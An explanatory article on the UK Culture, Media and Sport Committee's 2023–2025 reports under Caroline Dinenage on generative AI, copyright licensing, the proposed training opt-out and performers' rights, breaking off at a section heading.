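# The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's reports on AI and creative work under Caroline Dinenage

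## The committee, UK copyright law and the 2023 report on AI

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the UK government's culture department. Between August 2023 and April 2025, under the Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage, it published three reports that deal with generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, music or video on request. *Connected tech* (2023) covered AI and creative technology. The second report, in April 2024, was about creators' pay. Silicon Scotland reported that MPs had found many artists' royalties were still falling, partly because digital distribution pays them less than physical sales did. The third, in April 2025, covered British film and high-end television (expensive scripted programmes). According to SCL's *Select Committee report on British film and high-end television* (2025), its main request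 on AI was that developers should need a licence whenever they train a model on creative work.

People who make creative work for a living have two reasons to be concerned about AI. AI companies build their systems from billions of existing items, many of them in copyright and many used without a licence. Ministers concede in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the finished systems can then compete with the people whose work went into them. The committee wanted AI companies to ask creators for consent and pay them before training on their work, and it wanted legal protection against imitation. By early December 2026 ministers had dropped the plan the committee opposed most but had not legislated for what it wanted.

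### What a select committee can do

Each government department has a Commons select committee of up to 11 MPs that examines its spending, policies and administration. The committees choose their own inquiries, gather written and oral evidence and publish their findings, and the government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, as the UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains. A select committee cannot change the law or give ministers orders, and the government may reject every recommendation as long as it replies. The deadline is only a convention. Westminster Brief's *Point of Order* records an MP complaining to the Commons in June 2026 that the health department's reply to a committee report was two months overdue, though the MP could do little more than ask the chair for guidance.

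MPs elected Dinenage chair in a ballot of the whole House on 17 May 2023. She took 198 votes and beat two fellow Conservatives, Damian Collins and Damian Green, according to Digital TV Europe's *Dame Caroline Dinenage elected chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee* (2023). She had been the department's minister for digital and culture from February 2020 to September 2021, as Arts Professional noted. She held the chair until Parliament dissolved for the general election in May 2024, and the UK Parliament's *Dame Caroline Dinenage* lists her as chair again from 9 September that year.

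The 2023 inquiry began while Julian Knight was chair. Parliament's entry for the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Eleventh Report* (2023) dates the inquiry's start to 12 May 2022, a year before Dinenage's election. The committee held the last of its six evidence sessions on 31 January 2023, so she inherited a finished body of evidence. She put a draft report to the members on 18 July 2023. Nine of the eleven attended, including Damian Green. They came from the Conservatives, Labour and the Scottish National Party, and the minutes record no vote against any paragraph.

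Members had set out to study connected devices, a broader subject than AI. They split the results into two reports after the government moved digital policy from the culture department to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee still claimed a role in technology policy that affected its own sectors, including AI in the creative industries, but it would now be arguing about copyright with ministers in a department it did not primarily oversee.

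### Copying, exceptions and performers' rights

The main UK copyright statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA). It gives the owner of a work control over certain acts, most relevantly copying. Anyone else who wants to copy the work needs a licence or an exception. Copyright protects how something is expressed but not the underlying facts or ideas, so a journalist may repeat the facts in a rival's article but may not copy the article itself.

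AI developers rely on that distinction. Google, for instance, told the government that its models are networks of learned relationships, not databases of stored works. Even if that is true of the finished model, making one involves copying at stages the UK Government sets out. A developer first downloads a collection of works and prepares it by removing duplicates, breaking text into small units and compressing images. The developer then runs the material through the model many times while adjusting its internal numbers. The download is plainly a copy, and so is a compressed version if it retains the original creative expression. Making these copies in the UK without a licence infringes copyright unless an exception applies.

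In *Getty Images v Stability AI* in 2025, the High Court considered the separate question of whether a trained model itself counts as a copy. The judge accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found no evidence that Stability's model contained any of the works at issue. The ruling was the first in the UK on copyright and AI training, and it was under appeal when the government described it in March 2026.

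One of the two relevant exceptions allows some temporary copying under strict conditions. The other, section 29A of the CDPA, dates from 2014 and allows text and data mining (TDM), which means using software to search large bodies of material for patterns. It applies only to non-commercial research, so a university team can copy thousands of novels to study how English prose changed, but a company that wants to use them for a product has to license them.

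Copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where the copying takes place applies. This complicates everything the committee went on to ask for. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States, where they argue that fair use covers them. A strict British licensing rule would not apply directly to that training. It would most affect smaller British firms that adapt existing models on specialist material in the UK.

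Performers have different rights from authors. A singer or actor often owns no copyright in a recording of their performance, because under the CDPA the producer is the first owner of copyright in a sound recording, and the producer and principal director are the first owners of copyright in a film. Performers instead have a separate set of rights under Part 2 of the Act. They can refuse to let someone record a live performance, and they can control the copying and distribution of recordings, although they frequently sign those rights away.

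Performers also have moral rights, which protect reputation more than income. The attribution right lets them claim credit for a performance, and the integrity right lets them object to a distortion that damages their reputation. They can waive these rights but cannot sell them. *The Performances (Moral Rights, etc.) Regulations 2006* added the rights to the CDPA, but only for live performances and sound recordings, as the law firm Wiggin points out. A singer can therefore object if someone distorts a recorded song in a way that harms their reputation, but an actor has no equivalent right over a filmed scene.

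### The 2022 exception and the retreat

The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright and patents, began asking in September 2020 whether the law suited AI. In response, copyright owners said they feared an exception for commercial text and data mining (TDM). The IPO consulted again from October 2021 to January 2022, and on 28 June 2022 ministers announced that they would legislate to allow TDM for any purpose, including profit.

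Under the UK Government's plan, anyone with lawful access to a work could mine it without further permission. In *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, ministers presented this as a benefit of leaving the EU that would make Britain a location of choice for AI development. They said owners could still charge for access and would lose only the ability to charge extra for mining. That offered some reassurance to publishers with paywalls, but very little to photographers whose pictures were on open websites. The plan also gave owners no way to opt out, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog noted. The EU's general exception lets owners reserve their rights, so Britain's proposal went further than EU law.

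The creative industries objected. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, who ran the trade body UK Music, called the plan a green light for "music laundering", in which a company could copy songs it did not own, train a system on them and legally sell the result. Pinsent Masons reported that Dan Conway of the Publishers Association described the plan as "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" and said that reforms to improve licensing would be better. In January 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to pause the plan, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*.

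Two weeks later, ministers backed away from the plan. On 31 January the culture minister Julia Lopez told the Commons committee, at its last hearing, that the strength of feeling had probably surprised the IPO and that she was fairly confident its more permissive options would go no further. The next day George Freeman, the minister for intellectual property, told MPs in a debate that the proposals "were not correct", as UK Music's *Cross-Party MPs Support Against Copyright Exception Leads To Key Ministerial Announcement* (2023) approvingly reported.

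The committee was asking ministers to drop a proposal they had already disowned. The request still had a purpose, because ministers had withdrawn the proposal only in remarks at a hearing and in a debate, and Freeman had promised to consult properly on new proposals. Ministers also had no clear position yet on generative AI and intellectual property, although Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended in March 2023 that they announce one.

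### The report of August 2023

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's central argument was that the law already struck the right balance. Researchers could mine copyrighted works without permission for non-commercial purposes, and everyone else could buy a licence. In the committee's view, a broad exception would take away creators' ability to license their work for commercial mining and reduce art to "mere 'inputs'" for AI development.

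The committee took this mostly from a few witnesses. Svana Gisla, who produces the virtual concert ABBA Voyage, called the exception "terrible" and said artists had a hard enough time surviving without having to compete against computers. Dr Matthew Cole of the Fairwork Project, a research group, thought mining a public library or film archive might be acceptable, depending on the use, but saw an obvious harm where a large corporation profits from people's work and shares nothing with them. Dr Yiyun Kang, a digital artist, disliked the idea but suspected that most countries would end up adopting it, and wanted to discuss its limits.

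Kang also gave the committee its example of how much companies want creative material. The electronics firm LG had donated 18 display panels to the Royal College of Art, and in return it could use the winning students' work for five years. The example is an odd fit because the passage the committee quoted does not concern AI training, and LG bargained for rights, which is roughly what the committee wanted AI developers to do.

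This is thin evidence for a policy affecting two large industries. Nobody put a figure on what creators would lose. Gisla and Kang gave evidence on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they were speaking about a technology that few people had used. The developers' case appears only second-hand, in the IPO's account of its consultation. They argued that licences cost too much and are hard to obtain when a dataset has thousands of owners, and that investment will go to countries with looser rules. The committee's response to the complaint about licences was to help small developers get them, but it reported the warning about investment without answering it.

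If commercial users can already license what they need, those who want to remove the owner's right to refuse ought to show why the market cannot work. But the IPO had mostly shown that licensing was expensive and inconvenient. This argument did not depend on a forecast of losses.

The committee recommended that ministers not pursue a broad exception for text and data mining, and that they state clearly that using copyright work in AI requires a licence. To help small developers, ministers should look at licensing schemes for technical material and at deals with trade bodies and the organisations that manage rights for many owners. They should also consider how creators could find out whether a developer had used their work, and what redress they could have. The committee wanted a substantive update by the end of 2023. It also told the government to win back the trust of the creative industries,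 judging that the episode showed "a clear lack of understanding" of their needs. In the press release, quoted in DailyAI's *UK government embarks on U-turn surrounding AI copyright exemption*, Dinenage said that a "chorus of warnings" from musicians, authors and artists about lasting harm should be enough to make ministers take notice.

The committee also considered what AI systems produce, and found a gap in the law. Performers' rights attach to recordings of performances. If someone uses AI to generate a new performance in an actor's voice, they have not recorded the actor or copied a recording, so those rights do not apply. Equity, the performers' union, had raised this in written evidence, adding that performers cannot properly authorise such imitation in their contracts because the law does not recognise it.

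For ABBA Voyage, the four members of ABBA spent five weeks performing in motion-capture suits, younger body doubles then worked from the results, and 800 visual effects artists built the avatars. The band approved all of it. By contrast, a song that appeared online in April 2023 imitated the vocals of Drake and The Weeknd without their consent. According to the UK Government, it drew more than nine million views and streams before it was removed.

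The Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked the government to protect performers against this kind of misuse. It said ministers should, at minimum, ratify the 2012 Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances by the time they replied to the report. The UK signed the treaty in 2013 but could not ratify it independently while an EU member. The government promised in May 2022 to implement it, but had not done so more than a year later.

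### The reply of January 2024

The government replied about seven weeks after the two-month deadline. Viscount Camrose, a minister in the science and technology department, sent the response on 20 December 2023 and apologised for the delay. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee published it in January as *Connected tech* (2024).

Ministers agreed with the committee that an AI developer who reproduces a copyright work infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception covers the copying. They also confirmed in writing that they would not proceed with the "original proposal", made in 2022, for a broad text and data mining exception. The committee had asked for this, but the commitment covered only the 2022 plan and did not rule out a different exception.

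The government offered a code of practice on copyright and AI in place of the exception. The IPO was drafting the code with a working group of AI firms, creators, performers and rights holders. Wiggin's *AI and creative technology* describes the code's purpose as making licences for data mining more available. Much of the reply relied on this code, which was voluntary and did not yet exist. Ministers expected to announce the outcome in early 2024, but the working group failed to agree on a code.

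Ministers were vaguer on other points. The committee had asked how creators could find out that a developer had used their work and what they could do about it. Ministers again pointed to the code, and to an extra £77 million of support for the creative industries, which did not address the question. They said nothing specific about licensing schemes for small developers. They mentioned BridgeAI, a £100 million programme, but it is meant to help businesses, including creative firms, adopt AI, not to help AI firms pay for creative work. For the substantive update, ministers listed the roundtables they had held, acknowledged the industry's fears and referred the committee to documents still to come.

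The government was more candid about performers in its reply. It restated its commitment to the Beijing Treaty and said that it had consulted on draft legislation between September and November 2023. It expected the treaty to come into force for the UK in the second half of 2024, but a minister was still "considering options" in April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Performing Arts* (2026).

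Ratifying the Beijing Treaty would give UK performers control over the copying, distribution, commercial rental and online release of their audiovisual performances in other treaty countries. They often lack those rights abroad and lose money as a result, according to the UK Government's *Impact Assessment on Beijing Treaty (Rights in Audiovisual Performances)*. The economic effect within the UK would be modest, because UK law already meets most of the treaty's standards. However, actors and other screen performers would gain the moral rights that singers already have in their recordings.

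Neither change would stop a deepfake, a synthetic imitation made to pass as the real person. If a producer used AI to alter a filmed scene so that an actor appeared to say something vile, the scene would still contain the actor's real performance. The actor could object under the new integrity right if the alteration was objectively and substantially damaging to their reputation and they had not waived the right. But if someone generated an entirely new scene with a convincing copy of the actor's face and voice, it would contain no performance by the actor to attribute or distort. The treaty would not apply, for the same reason that the existing performers' rights do not.

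Other areas of law help only in some cases. People in the UK have no general right in their own image. A star might sue for passing off, the legal claim against selling goods as someone else's, but that requires an established commercial reputation, which the UK Government doubts lesser-known artists could prove.

In their reply, ministers accepted that the treaty has no specific provisions on deepfakes and said the IPO would work with other departments to explore the case for stronger protection. The committee had described ratification as a minimum but had not specified what stronger protection should involve, so the government had no definite proposal on this to accept or refuse.

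## Creators' pay and the opt-out proposal, April 2024 to February 2025

Ministers abandoned the voluntary code within weeks of their January 2024 reply. Mishcon de Reya's *Creator remuneration* (2024) attributes the working group's failure to the wide gap between the two sides. A year later, Matt Rogerson, the Financial Times' director of public policy, blamed the technology companies for the collapse in evidence to MPs (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025). That is the rights holders' account, and the developers may well have a different one.

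The group's failure hurt creators more than developers, who could carry on as before. Creators still had no way to find out whose work had gone into a model. Ministers had said they could legislate if the group failed, but they chose more talks, this time led by the culture and technology departments.

### The report on creators' pay

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee began looking into creators' earnings in September 2023 and published *Creator remuneration* on 10 April 2024. Members thought further talks with no clear aim were unlikely to have "any meaningful effect", and that "the status quo simply favours AI developers". They wanted creators to have proper means of enforcing their consent and getting fair compensation when developers use their work. They also called on ministers to set measurable objectives for the talks and "a definitive deadline" (quoted in Wiggin's *Creator Remuneration*)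 for stepping in with legislation.

This went further than the 2023 report, which had mainly asked ministers to leave the law alone and say clearly what it meant. But the committee left ministers to decide when to legislate and how a creator would enforce consent. Its evidence of harm included the account of one actor, John Hollingworth, which can't show how many jobs had been lost. He told members that AI was "stripping jobs from British actors as we speak", according to The Courier.

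The committee's largest request for new money concerned private copying, where people copy a song or film they own from one device to another. The request had little to do with AI. UK law has no exception for private copying. Ministers introduced one in 2014, without any payment to creators, but a judicial review overturned it. Many other countries allow private copying and compensate creators through a small levy on devices or blank media. In 2018 these levies raised €286 million in Germany, €239 million in France and €110 million in Italy.

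A group of British organisations that collect royalties for creators had proposed a version called the Smart Fund. Manufacturers would pay a small fraction of each device's value into a fund for creators and community projects. To use invented numbers, if the fee were 1% and a phone cost £400, the manufacturer would pay £4 per phone, and sales of 10 million phones would raise £40 million. If community projects received a tenth, £36 million would be left for creators. A society that represented 60,000 writers and received a tenth of that £36 million would have £3.6 million to share out, an average of £60 each.

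Supporters of the fund estimated that it would raise £250–300 million a year. At the illustrative rate of 1%, that would require at least £25 billion of device sales, so the fee would have to be higher or cover far more than phones. The committee responded to the concern that shoppers would end up paying by citing an analysis that found no evidence of higher device prices in countries with higher levies.

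British creators could also miss out on payments when people abroad copy their work, because many EU countries forbid their collecting societies to pay societies in countries without a statutory scheme. The committee asked for a scheme within 12 months that would at least protect these payments.

Third, the committee asked for a Freelancers' Commissioner. About a third of the creative workforce is self-employed, according to The Independent, and the committee thought freelancers missed out on government help because nobody represented them. The commissioner would have powers across departments and take up problems such as inconsistent contracts and poor working conditions.

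### Labour's response

Labour won the general election in July 2024, so a different government answered the report. Its response, published on 1 November, came from Sir Chris Bryant, the minister for the creative industries, and Feryal Clark, the minister for AI.

On AI, the government accepted that the position was "less than ideal" for both developers and creators, and that fixing it might take legislation, according to Music Week's *UK government responds to MPs' streaming remuneration report*. It hoped to announce next steps soon but did not give the deadline the committee had asked for.

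The government did not commit to the Smart Fund either. It said it would explore private copying further with the IPO and the creative industries, according to Directors UK's *Government responds to creator remuneration report* (2024). Almost two years later, Dinenage told the writers' collecting society ALCS, in *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), that the government had still not ruled the fund out but wanted more research, because streaming might have reduced private copying. That objection is reasonable, since someone who streams an album has less reason to copy it, and the levy is supposed to pay for copying.

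Freelancers did a little better. Ministers agreed to explore the case for a commissioner, and they pointed to the protections in their new Employment Rights Bill. (They eventually appointed Freelance Champions instead.)

The committee had also asked for fundamental reform of music streaming, where the owners of recordings receive up to four times as much money as the owners of songs. Complete Music Update's *Streaming inequalities should be resolved via Creator Remuneration Working Group* (2024) reports that ministers left this to an industry working group and reserved the right to consider other measures if it failed. Ministers had made a similar threat about the AI code, without result.

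In October 2024, Dinenage wrote to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, after reports that the new government might revive a copyright exception for AI training. She urged ministers to reject the idea.

### The December 2024 consultation

The government opened a ten-week consultation on copyright and AI on 17 December. The UK Government set out four options:

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in every case.
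- Option 2: create a broad exception for data mining.
- Option 3: create an exception for data mining, but let owners opt out and make developers be more open about what they use.

Option 2 was close to the plan the previous government had dropped. Ministers preferred option 3, which would let developers train on a work without permission or payment unless its owner had expressly reserved the rights, in which case they would need a licence. Developers could therefore use the work of an author who had never heard of the scheme.

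Bryant told MPs that the exception, the opt-out and the transparency rules were "contingent upon each other", according to the House of Commons' *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He promised not to go ahead without a technical solution that let people reserve their rights easily. He had spent part of the previous weekend online, pretending to be musicians and artists, and had found it "phenomenally difficult" to opt out of anything. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked for an example of an opt-out system that had worked, he said there were none.

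The most familiar method is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The file applies only to the website it is on, so a photographer who puts one on her own site has no protection for copies of her pictures on other people's sites. Scrapers can also ignore the file.

Sebastian Posth, the founder of the rights-management company Liccium, described to MPs an opt-out method that identifies a work by its content. The owner runs standard software that calculates a short code from the file's content, then attaches a statement such as "no AI training" to the code, signs it digitally and puts it in a public registry. A developer who finds a copy of the work anywhere runs the same software, gets the same or a similar code and looks it up. This still works if somebody has removed the photographer's name from an image file, because the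 code comes from the picture. The International Organization for Standardization published the code as a standard only in May 2024. The method still depends on owners registering their works and developers checking the registry.

### The case for an opt-out

Ministers' first argument was for legal certainty. In the foreword to the UK government's *AI and Copyright Consultation*, they called the application of copyright law to AI training "disputed" and said the uncertainty was undermining investment. Bryant argued against waiting for the courts, because cases are expensive and judges in different countries may disagree. He feared that if Britain did nothing, developers elsewhere would scrape all UK content within two or three years. He wanted them to train in Britain instead, under British law, on works they had licensed and paid for.

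The Liberal Democrat spokesperson replied that the law was already clear and commercial developers needed a licence. The previous government had said much the same in writing a year before. But neither the licence requirement nor a British opt-out would directly cover training in the United States. The argument for an opt-out is stronger when it is about investment, because some training may move to Britain if it is lawful and easy there.

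Bryant thought a stricter rule was also risky. If Britain required permission first, developers could still train abroad on British works but might be unable to offer the resulting models in the UK, which would hurt every business that wanted to use them. He also rejected the choice between opt-in and opt-out as a false one, because an opt-out that was easy enough to use "might look remarkably like opt in". His argument depended on how easy the opt-out would be to use, and no system existed to judge.

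The EU already had an opt-out, and matching it would spare companies from following two sets of rules. RAi UK (2025), a research programme on responsible AI, agreed that alignment could help systems work together across borders, but criticised a broad opt-out for putting too much of the burden on self-employed creators and small rights holders.

The Startup Coalition, a group with about 4,000 companies in its network, wanted looser rules than the opt-out compromise. Its representative, Vinous Ali, told MPs that it preferred option 2. She said that founders choose between countries, and that the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel were all more permissive. The public internet is the largest source of training data, and in her view more data makes models more accurate. She compared training to a student learning from books without copying them out. If ministers would not choose option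 2, she wanted rules no stricter than the EU's.

### The joint hearing

Ali was one of six witnesses at a joint session of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 4 February 2025. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, led the first half and Dinenage the second. Google and OpenAI declined the committees' invitations because the consultation was still open.

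Onwurah asked the first three witnesses to answer yes or no on whether it was technically possible to identify every piece of creative content that goes into a large language model. Ali said no, while Posth and James Smith said yes. Smith ran Human Native AI, a marketplace where AI companies buy data from rights holders. Posth and Smith sold services that transparency rules would make more valuable, while Ali spoke for companies that would have to pay for compliance. Onwurah later summed up their answers as a split over whether a fully comprehensive opt-out was possible. That is a different question, because a developer could list everything it had trained on and still have ignored every opt-out.

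The witnesses were more cautious about timing. Posth said his technology was at an early stage, and that the European Commission had invited bids for a feasibility study two weeks earlier. Smith said the timing depended on what ministers required, since robots.txt arguably already let a whole organisation opt out. Rogerson expected a successor to robots.txt to take two or three years, and even that would only let people state a preference, without preventing scraping.

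Ali mentioned the cost of repeatedly checking whether an owner had since opted out. Smith said a larger difficulty was that developers had already taken most of the open internet, which he called the "original sin". Opting out could keep a novel out of future models, but it would not remove the novel from models already trained on it.

The second panel consisted of people whose work the developers wanted. The composer Max Richter said he could not find out whether a company had used his music, though AI models could easily produce pieces that sounded uncannily like his. He wanted an opt-in because he did not see how one artist could police companies worth billions.

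Richter said that the average income of a professional musician in the UK was £30,000 and that more than half earned £14,000 or less, which would mean that a minority earned far more than the rest. He gave no source for these figures. He argued that streaming had already upended musicians' finances and that there was "no room for less money". He did not claim that AI had cut anyone's pay, and the figures do not show that it had.

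Publishers faced a more immediate threat. Sajeeda Merali, who heads the Professional Publishers Association, said that magazines earn money when readers visit their websites, mostly through Google, and that people were starting to get answers from chatbots instead. Some of her members feared that opting out of Google's AI training would push them down the search results. If they were right, the opt-out would be of little use to them even if the technology worked perfectly.

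Neither Merali nor Rogerson opposed selling to AI companies. The Financial Times already had a contract with OpenAI. Merali thought voluntary collective licensing would help smaller publishers, and pointed out that one existing British scheme had paid publishers more than £43 million in the past year. Rogerson wanted ministers to keep copyright law as it was and add transparency rules, and complained that the consultation did not include this combination.

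### The letter of 25 February

The two chairs wrote to Nandy and to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, on the day the consultation closed. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. lawmakers back artists’ protest against government plans* that the main newspapers all ran the same protest on their covers that morning. The chairs started from the principle that everyone should be paid fairly for creative work. Mann (2025) reports in *MPs respond to AI, copyright consultation* that they asked for practical measures to show what data developers train on, and urged ministers not to press ahead with the opt-out without a working technical solution that was accessible to all.

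Bryant had already promised the last of these in December. The chairs' position was also softer than the one the Culture, Media and Sport Committee had taken in 2023, when it opposed a broad exception outright. Their own statements suggest this was because they could agree that the tools did not exist yet, but might have disagreed about what to do once they did. Dinenage compared the opt-out to letting burglars into any house without a sign forbidding theft, whereas Onwurah was confident that technology could deliver a solution and thought the status quo unsustainable.

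Kyle and Nandy (2025) replied on 21 March that they had received more than 11,500 responses and had made no decision. The chairs had asked for a full impact assessment of each option. The ministers pointed to the assessment they had published with the consultation and admitted that little public evidence was available. The chairs had also asked for robust ways to enforce copyright and give creators redress. Under that heading, the ministers wrote only that they would not legislate for an exception until the technology for opting out worked.

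## The film and television report of April 2025

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee rejected the opt-out outright in *British film and high-end television* (2025), published on 10 April, six weeks after the two chairs' letter. The inquiry began before the consultation, on 19 July 2023, according to Parliament's entry for the report. It stopped in May 2024 because of the general election, and a largely new set of members reopened it on 31 October.

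One of the report's eight chapters is about AI. Dinenage told the Commons in July 2025 that the report made 35 recommendations (Hansard, 2025). Six are about AI, and most of the others deal with funding, training and cinemas. In *Rebalancing Our Audio-visual Ecosystem*, Aylett and Tongue (2025) singled out a proposed 5% levy on streaming companies' UK subscription income, which would help pay for British television.

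Members set out their requests on AI in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the seventh chapter. They asked the government to:

- fund, at the Spending Review, the British Film Institute's development of an AI observatory and a "tech demonstrator hub";
- have its AI Sector Champion for the creative industries, once appointed, work with the industry on a certification scheme for the ethical use of generative AI, and make certification mandatory for UK-based broadcasters and for productions that claim tax incentives or National Lottery funding;
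- abandon its preference for an opt-out, and require AI developers to license any copyrighted works before training on them;
- legislate so that nobody can interpret historical contract waivers as allowing AI tools to use recorded performances;
- review the CDPA and the UK's data protection framework within six months, to consider whether preventing the unlicensed use of data for AI requires further legislation;
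- implement the Beijing Treaty within six months, including unwaivable moral rights in audiovisual performances.

### Film-makers who already used AI

The first witnesses on AI after the inquiry reopened wanted to use more of the technology. At a House of Commons hearing on 11 December 2024, Martin Adams described how his company, Metaphysic, had altered Tom Hanks's face so he could play a man from age 19 to 85 in the film *Here*. Nick Lynes's company, Flawless, changes actors' lip movements to fit new lines or a translation. Benjamin Field had produced *Virtually Parkinson*, which uses a licensed copy of the broadcaster Michael Parkinson's voice.

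All three said they worked with consent, and Field and Lynes had commercial reasons to. Field had found American studios too nervous to use AI, and his conversations with buyers kept returning to whether the software had been trained on licensed material. He thought clear British rules would let producers sell AI-assisted programmes abroad as legally safe. Lynes said a company could not steal people's performances and then sell them back to the same people. Flawless had built software that sends an actor an altered line through an app, so the actor can approve it or record a new version.

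This is useful evidence that some AI companies can accept licensing. But these companies had already paid for licensed data, so a strict rule would hurt their competitors more than them. The committee did not quote anyone who builds large general-purpose models.

The evidence for the observatory and the hub came mainly from the British Film Institute (BFI), the public body for film, which was asking for the money. Its chief executive, Ben Roberts, explained the plans at a House of Commons hearing on 28 January 2025. The observatory would bring together academics and researchers and update the industry twice a year, and the hub would let film-makers try the tools. Roberts also said the BFI had begun asking lottery funding applicants whether they had used AI or planned to, and 8% said yes. That could mean film-makers need help to get started, that few want to use AI, or that some don't want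 to admit using it. The committee gave no cost for either project.

Some producers wanted rules on AI. Jane Featherstone, whose company made *Chernobyl* and *Black Doves*, told a House of Commons hearing on 7 January that her staff used AI for internal presentations but never for anything editorial, because she wanted to understand the rules first. When an MP mentioned that the industry was calling for regulation, she said "Please help." She also welcomed the idea of a certificate.

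The certificate was modelled on albert, a scheme for measuring a production's carbon footprint. Field, who was discussing an AI version with the film and television academy BAFTA, told the December hearing that albert had been voluntary for two or three years before the BBC and others made it compulsory. He thought AI could do too much damage in that time and wanted legislation quickly. Lynes said a hurried law could do more harm than good, because distributors were already avoiding legally doubtful tools and the unions were powerful enough to restrain producers. Field replied that the industry had spent up to two years agreeing its principles, and the committee sided with him.

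Making tax relief conditional on a certificate would give productions a strong reason to comply with the scheme. Aylett and Tongue cite the committee's figures that US companies accounted for 87% of spending on film production in the UK and 82% on high-end television. Many US productions claim the relief, so the scheme would affect Hollywood studios as well as the BBC. It could drive some of that work away if a studio could not prove what its software had trained on. The committee did not estimate how many productions would fail to qualify, or say whether a certificate would require fully licensed training data. It said only that the scheme should consider the interests of copyright holders, creatives and audiences.

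The scheme would not cover advertising or video games. Dr Mathilde Pavis, a legal consultant specialising in synthetic media, warned the December hearing that people who work on independent films often support themselves with jobs in those industries, which have weaker guidelines and may lose more work to AI.

### The case against the opt-out

Pavis was also one of the committee's two main witnesses against the opt-out. The other was Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data. Both spoke on 11 December, six days before the government published its consultation, so they were criticising the EU's opt-out, which Britain was rumoured to be planning to copy. The government's preferred option was similar enough that most of their objections applied to it too.

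In the House of Commons transcript, Newton-Rex mainly objected that owners cannot opt out copies of their work that other people control. The committee quoted him calling the opt-out an "illusion" that gave owners no real control, but it did not discuss Sebastian Posth's registry, which is meant to solve the problem of copies controlled by others. The registry would not address Newton-Rex's other complaint, that most people miss the chance to opt out when they get one. He said there was good data on this but gave no figures.

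Pavis thought the opt-out was probably unlawful. Several copyright treaties that bind the UK contain the three-step test. As she summarised it, an exception must be limited to certain circumstances, not interfere with the owner's commercial use of the work and not place an undue burden on the owner. The opt-out would be hard to reconcile with these conditions because it would cover commercial training in general, some publishers already sell licences for that use, and owners would have to take action to keep control they now have automatically.

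When an MP put this to Bryant at the January House of Commons hearing, he said he presumed she thought the EU was already in breach. He added that the best course was for the major economies to move in the same direction. The committee wrote that he "seemed unconcerned". His reply did not settle the legal question, because Britain and the EU could both be in breach. But EU lawmakers evidently read the treaties differently from Pavis, and the committee cited no court ruling or second legal opinion in support of her view.

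She also told MPs that studies showed scrapers ignoring opt-outs in the EU, and offered to share the studies. The committee repeated the claim, but its footnote cites only her testimony.

Bryant was more persuasive when he argued that a technical solution might be less difficult than critics thought. He said many British newspaper groups had signed up to an AI service that shows which papers an answer draws on and pays them in proportion. Dinenage pointed out that identifying a source does not create a licence to use it. Tracing the sources of an answer also differs from keeping a work out of training. Bryant's official, Alastair Jones, could not say how long a solution would take, and Bryant accepted that the government might end up doing nothing.

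The Culture, Media and Sport Committee concluded that an opt-out could damage Britain's reputation with investors in film and television. It had little direct evidence for this and quoted no studio that planned to spend less. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, had called strong copyright "vital" to "sustaining investment", but that was in November 2023, more than a year before the opt-out proposal. Equity said only that weakening copyright "could impact inward investment".

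The committee relied on Newton-Rex to assess the effect on AI investment. He thought Britain could attract AI companies with data centres, tax breaks and visas. He argued that nobody needs to train on unlicensed creative work to cure cancer, and gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. His point is fair for AlphaFold but weaker for general-purpose language models, which learn from books and journalism and which people use for science and programming as well as writing. The committee left out the Startup Coalition's testimony, given at the joint hearing, that founders consider copyright rules when choosing a country.

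The biggest weakness in the licensing recommendation is that it does not mention training abroad. In January, Dinenage had suggested to Bryant that AI companies should need permission to use scraped work in the UK wherever they had scraped it, just as the Online Safety Act applies to harmful content in the UK wherever it originates. Bryant answered that this would need legislation. Broadcast's *Calls for more regional support also fed into CMS committee* reports that Equity's written evidence asked for much the same, along with a duty on developers to reveal which works they had scraped. The committee included neither measure in its six recommendations. A developer could therefore argue that the rule did not cover a model trained in California, and a British screenwriter would still struggle to find out whether the developer had used her scripts.

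### Fears about jobs

The committee also concluded that, for people who work in film and television, generative AI "threatens their earnings and future employment opportunities". The director James Hawes warned that AI might soon draft the outlines and scripts on which new writers learn their trade. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain feared that producers would pay writers less to polish AI drafts than to write originals. These predictions are reasonable, but the testimony included no figures for jobs lost or fees reduced.

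The report's main figures came from a survey by the union Equity, published in *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022). The committee wrote that 65% of performers think AI threatens employment in the performing arts, rising to 93% of audio artists. The survey's 430 respondents answered between 30 November 2021 and 4 January 2022, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. More than three years later, the committee used the figures in the present tense and gave the date only in a footnote. Opinion may well have hardened since the survey, but asking people whether they feel threatened can't show whether they have lost work.

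The committee cited a third figure from the same survey, that 79% of performers did not fully understand their rights before signing a contract for AI work. Equity asked this only of the 18% of respondents who had done such work, about 77 people, of whom about 61 said they had not fully understood their rights. "AI work" was a broad category, which included performance capture for 40% of this group.

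The committee's AI chapter did not cite better evidence that was available from a survey of screen performers, which University of Glasgow researchers carried out for the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS). BECS published the results as *Behind the Scenes* (2024), six months before the committee reported. The university's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earning* reports that 19% of respondents had received requests for images or audio to make a digital lookalike or soundalike, and that 8% had been copied without their consent. BECS represents performers and the answers are self-reported, but they describe things that had happened to the respondents.

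### An old contract and a cloned voice

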